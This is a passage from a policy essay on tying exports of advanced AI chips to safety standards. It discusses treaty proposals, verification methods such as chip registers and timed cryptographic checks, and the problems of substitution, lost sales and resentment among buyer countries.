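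The strictest plans would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) until developers know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit training and track chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would deny non-members the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. These proposals come closest to having both suppliers impose the same condition, so they would have the most leverage, but they would also require the most from two governments that have not yet agreed on a single test.

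Any of these schemes would need a long transition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only the European Union has binding AI-specific law in all four areas it examines. Japan and Kenya have some AI policy in every area but no binding law in any. If suppliers demanded binding law next year, they would have to refuse most of their customers or certify countries that did not meet the requirement.

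### Checking what a buyer does

Export controls depend on officials being able to detect violations, but the controls do not provide a way to do so. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), officials would need to confirm who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted customers from getting the same computing power through the cloud.

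Inspectors can do simple checks, such as comparing a sample of racks with a register. A frontier training run needs so many chips that random visits would probably catch a large fraud. Belfield also describes a remote check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor does not learn what the chip is computing, which protects trade secrets.

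| Check | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who is supposed to own each chip | A false report |
| Random inspection | Whether the chips are in the building | What they are computing |
| Timed puzzle | Whether a chip may be doing undeclared work | Which model it is training |
| Cloud customer checks | Who is renting the computing power | What the finished model can do |
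| Capability test | Whether a model can do something dangerous | A second model that nobody declared |

Only the last check deals directly with a model's safety. An exporter enforcing a frontier safety standard would need it and several of the others, because testers can examine only the models they know about. The testers would also need access to each model, and perhaps its weights, which a developer may be reluctant to give to a foreign government. O'Keefe would use both expert inspectors from an international body and reviews by other members, a method governments already use against money laundering.

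Enforcement could take a long time to organize. Belfield notes that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before members settled its model agreement on inspections. AI may develop too quickly for governments to take that long, so the first enforcement system would probably have to rely on chip records, cloud accounts and whatever tests the developers allow.

### Lost sales and substitutes

Companies will object that strict conditions drive customers away. If only American suppliers require a safety test, a Chinese supplier can advertise that it doesn't require one. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists lost market share among the drawbacks of export controls, along with persistent smuggling and uneven enforcement by allies.

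One reply is to keep the condition narrow. Chips of the kind Belfield would control make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, and only a few companies can afford a frontier training run. The rule would cost most customers nothing, including a hospital buying a server to read X-rays. It might affect Nvidia, because a small share of the world's chips can account for a large share of its income.

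Substitution is a more serious problem. Chatham House, citing DeepSeek, argues that developers can make up for missing hardware with better algorithms, so chips are a poor permanent chokepoint. It concedes that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. Belfield argued in September 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that a rival supply chain was years, if not decades, away. The claim about smuggling looks weaker now that the Commerce Department has extended its licence rules to five more countries because of diversion. The claim about a rival supply chain still has some force while Chinese chips remain in short supply.

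Selling the hardware does not give the exporter control over what runs on it. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* relays a warning that America might subsidize data centers abroad that end up running Chinese models. A safety condition could address this by covering any model above a certain capability, whoever made it. The data-center operator would then have to ask for a test report before hosting a Chinese model such as Kimi, just as it would for an American one.

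The surest way to limit substitution would be to get China to take part. O'Keefe accepts that his plan "would be seriously weakened" without China if Chinese efforts to build an independent chip industry succeed. As long as Chinese chips are scarce, the United States and its allies can impose some conditions without China's agreement. Later they may need that agreement, and by then China will have more bargaining power.

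### Resentment and pretexts

Buyers may comply and still resent the rules. Developing countries accused the Nuclear Suppliers Group of being a discriminatory cartel, and Strulak found that the group still had this reputation in many places fifteen years later. Belfield expects that countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent similar limits on chips. Resentful allies can also retaliate. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, warn that Japan and the Netherlands could stop cooperating on controls over chipmaking equipment if Washington restricted their own access too harshly.

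Supporters reply that membership should be open and bring real benefits. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to lead in deciding what help they get, partly because some feel that the nuclear bargain never delivered what it promised. The benefits of membership would offset some of c, making the condition easier for buyers to accept. But the inequality would remain, because a country without chip factories would still have to prove itself to countries that have them.

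Exporters could also use safety as a pretext for protecting their lead or extracting something else. In July 2025, CNAS recommended that data-center partnerships in the Gulf include safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking America in computing power. Those safeguards may be sensible strategy, but they have little to do with whether a model is safe. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the US government as packaging "even security standards" with the technology it exports, and analysts in Shanghai would probably see a US government safety test the same way.

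Publishing the conditions for access to chips would help exporters enforce safety standards. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want governments to know that a good enough offer can earn them better access, but they advise Washington not to specify exactly what it would take, so that it keeps its bargaining power. This might get Washington more from each negotiation, but it would be a mistake for a safety standard, because a buyer that doesn't know what the standard requires can't tell whether it was refused chips for failing to meet it or because of a trade dispute. A single published standard would also save work. They doubt that the State and Commerce departments have enough staff to negotiate dozens of separate deals, and note that the deal between Microsoft and G42 alone took months.

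An exporter accused of using safety standards as a pretext could best answer the charge by letting an outside body judge compliance and by holding its own companies to the same rule. The United States could not currently meet the second condition if it asked Kenya to require tests of frontier models, because no federal law requires OpenAI to conduct them.
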